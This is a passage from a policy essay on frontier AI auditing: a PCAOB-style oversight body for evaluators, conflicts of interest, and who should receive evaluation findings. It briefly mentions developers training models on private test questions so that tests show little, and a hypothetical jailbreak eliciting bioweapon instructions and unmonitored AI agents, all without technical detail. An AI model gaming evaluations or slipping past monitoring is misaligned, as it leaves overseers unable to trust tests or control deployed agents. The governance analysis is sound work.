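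Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to inspect and discipline auditors. It would be a nonprofit outside the government, so that it could pay salaries that attract experts. It could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and a government would have final approval of its standards. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments might share the power to appoint and remove board members, which would give other countries some say.

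The body could check an evaluation by having a second evaluator repeat it with the same access, much as engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. This would raise the chance of being caught, which is a term in the earlier inequality, and so give evaluators a reason to be accurate even when a developer had hired them.

Some evidence from accounting suggests that such oversight works. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors subject to PCAOB inspections did better audits than those the PCAOB was not allowed to inspect. The uninspected auditors mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences may explain part of the result. Another study they cite found that inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

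Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and similar groups, which would gain business if audits became compulsory. This is a reason for some caution about their case for more audits. It matters less for their proposal to create a body that oversees auditors, because that body would have power over their own employers.

An industry body could start work sooner than a public one, which would need a law. A government could later require that the industry's standards have its approval. But by then, evaluators and developers would have built their methods around those standards, and changing them would be harder.

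### Who should receive the findings

Whoever commissions an evaluation does not have to be the only one who receives it. A law could let the developer choose the evaluator but require the report to go straight to a regulator. A government institute could also test a model without telling the public anything.

The board has the simplest claim to the full report, because it can order management to fix a problem. Brundage and colleagues would give it to both the board and the relevant executives. Executives need the details to fix problems, but the evaluator should also send the report directly to the board so that nobody can soften it first.

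The evaluator's private test questions should stay hidden even from the developer. A company that has them can train a model to answer them, and the next test will then show little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on these materials without the evaluator's consent.

A regulator needs the findings when the board can't be trusted to act on them or when the danger extends beyond the company. Anthropic's October draft would have required evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. But an evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could have waited more than a month to report it. The requirement also covered only imminent risks, so an evaluator who found that a company's monitoring was failing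 might not have had to tell the government.

The 1995 law on illegal acts offers another way to do this. Under that law, a problem reaches the SEC only if the company fails to act. A similar rule for AI could give the board a few days to respond to a serious finding before the evaluator had to inform the regulator. The evaluator should report immediate dangers to the board and the regulator at the same time.

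Sending everything to the regulator makes it an attractive target for hackers, because it then holds reports on every developer's weaknesses. Stein and colleagues suggest security clearances for evaluators who work with the internals of highly capable models. A regulator that can't store such material safely could inspect it at the developer's offices instead.

Lawmakers also need some of the findings. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, proposed a federal testing program partly to give Congress evidence for future rules. Lawmakers need to know whether the same failure keeps happening at different companies, but they can usually do without the technical details.

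The public has a weaker claim than anyone else to the details of an evaluation, but it should still learn the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of what the evaluators examined, what they concluded and how confident they are, with a statement from the evaluators that the summary is fair. The full report should list anything the developer refused to show them, and there is rarely a good reason to leave that out of the summary.

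Suppose an evaluator discovers a way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon, and also finds that the company does not monitor a third of the AI agents its staff use. The table shows one reasonable way to share the two findings.

| Recipient | The method that defeats the safeguards | The gap in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Everything, at once | Everything |
| Regulator | Everything, at once | Everything, after the board has had a few days to respond |
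| Public | That the safeguards failed, and whether the company has fixed them | The size of the gap, without details that would help someone exploit it |

Security justifies withholding the method while it still works on any model people can use, but it doesn't justify hiding the gap in monitoring. Commercial secrecy can justify removing details of how a company trains its models, but not removing the conclusion that the models are unsafe.

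Raji and colleagues propose a registry of all audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to vetted people. If developers had to register each evaluation when it began, they could not commission three and publish only the most favorable. Companies could also be rewarded for fixing problems, as they are under the PCAOB's rules, which keep certain defects in an audit firm's work unpublished if the firm corrects them within 12 months. The period for AI would have to be much shorter, because a developer may replace its best model several times in a year.

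Someone also has to decide which redactions are justified. A developer that decides alone can call an embarrassing finding a security risk, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing what it removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration, or a decision by a standards body once one exists. A regulator that already has the full report could settle most disputes faster by comparing it with the redacted version.
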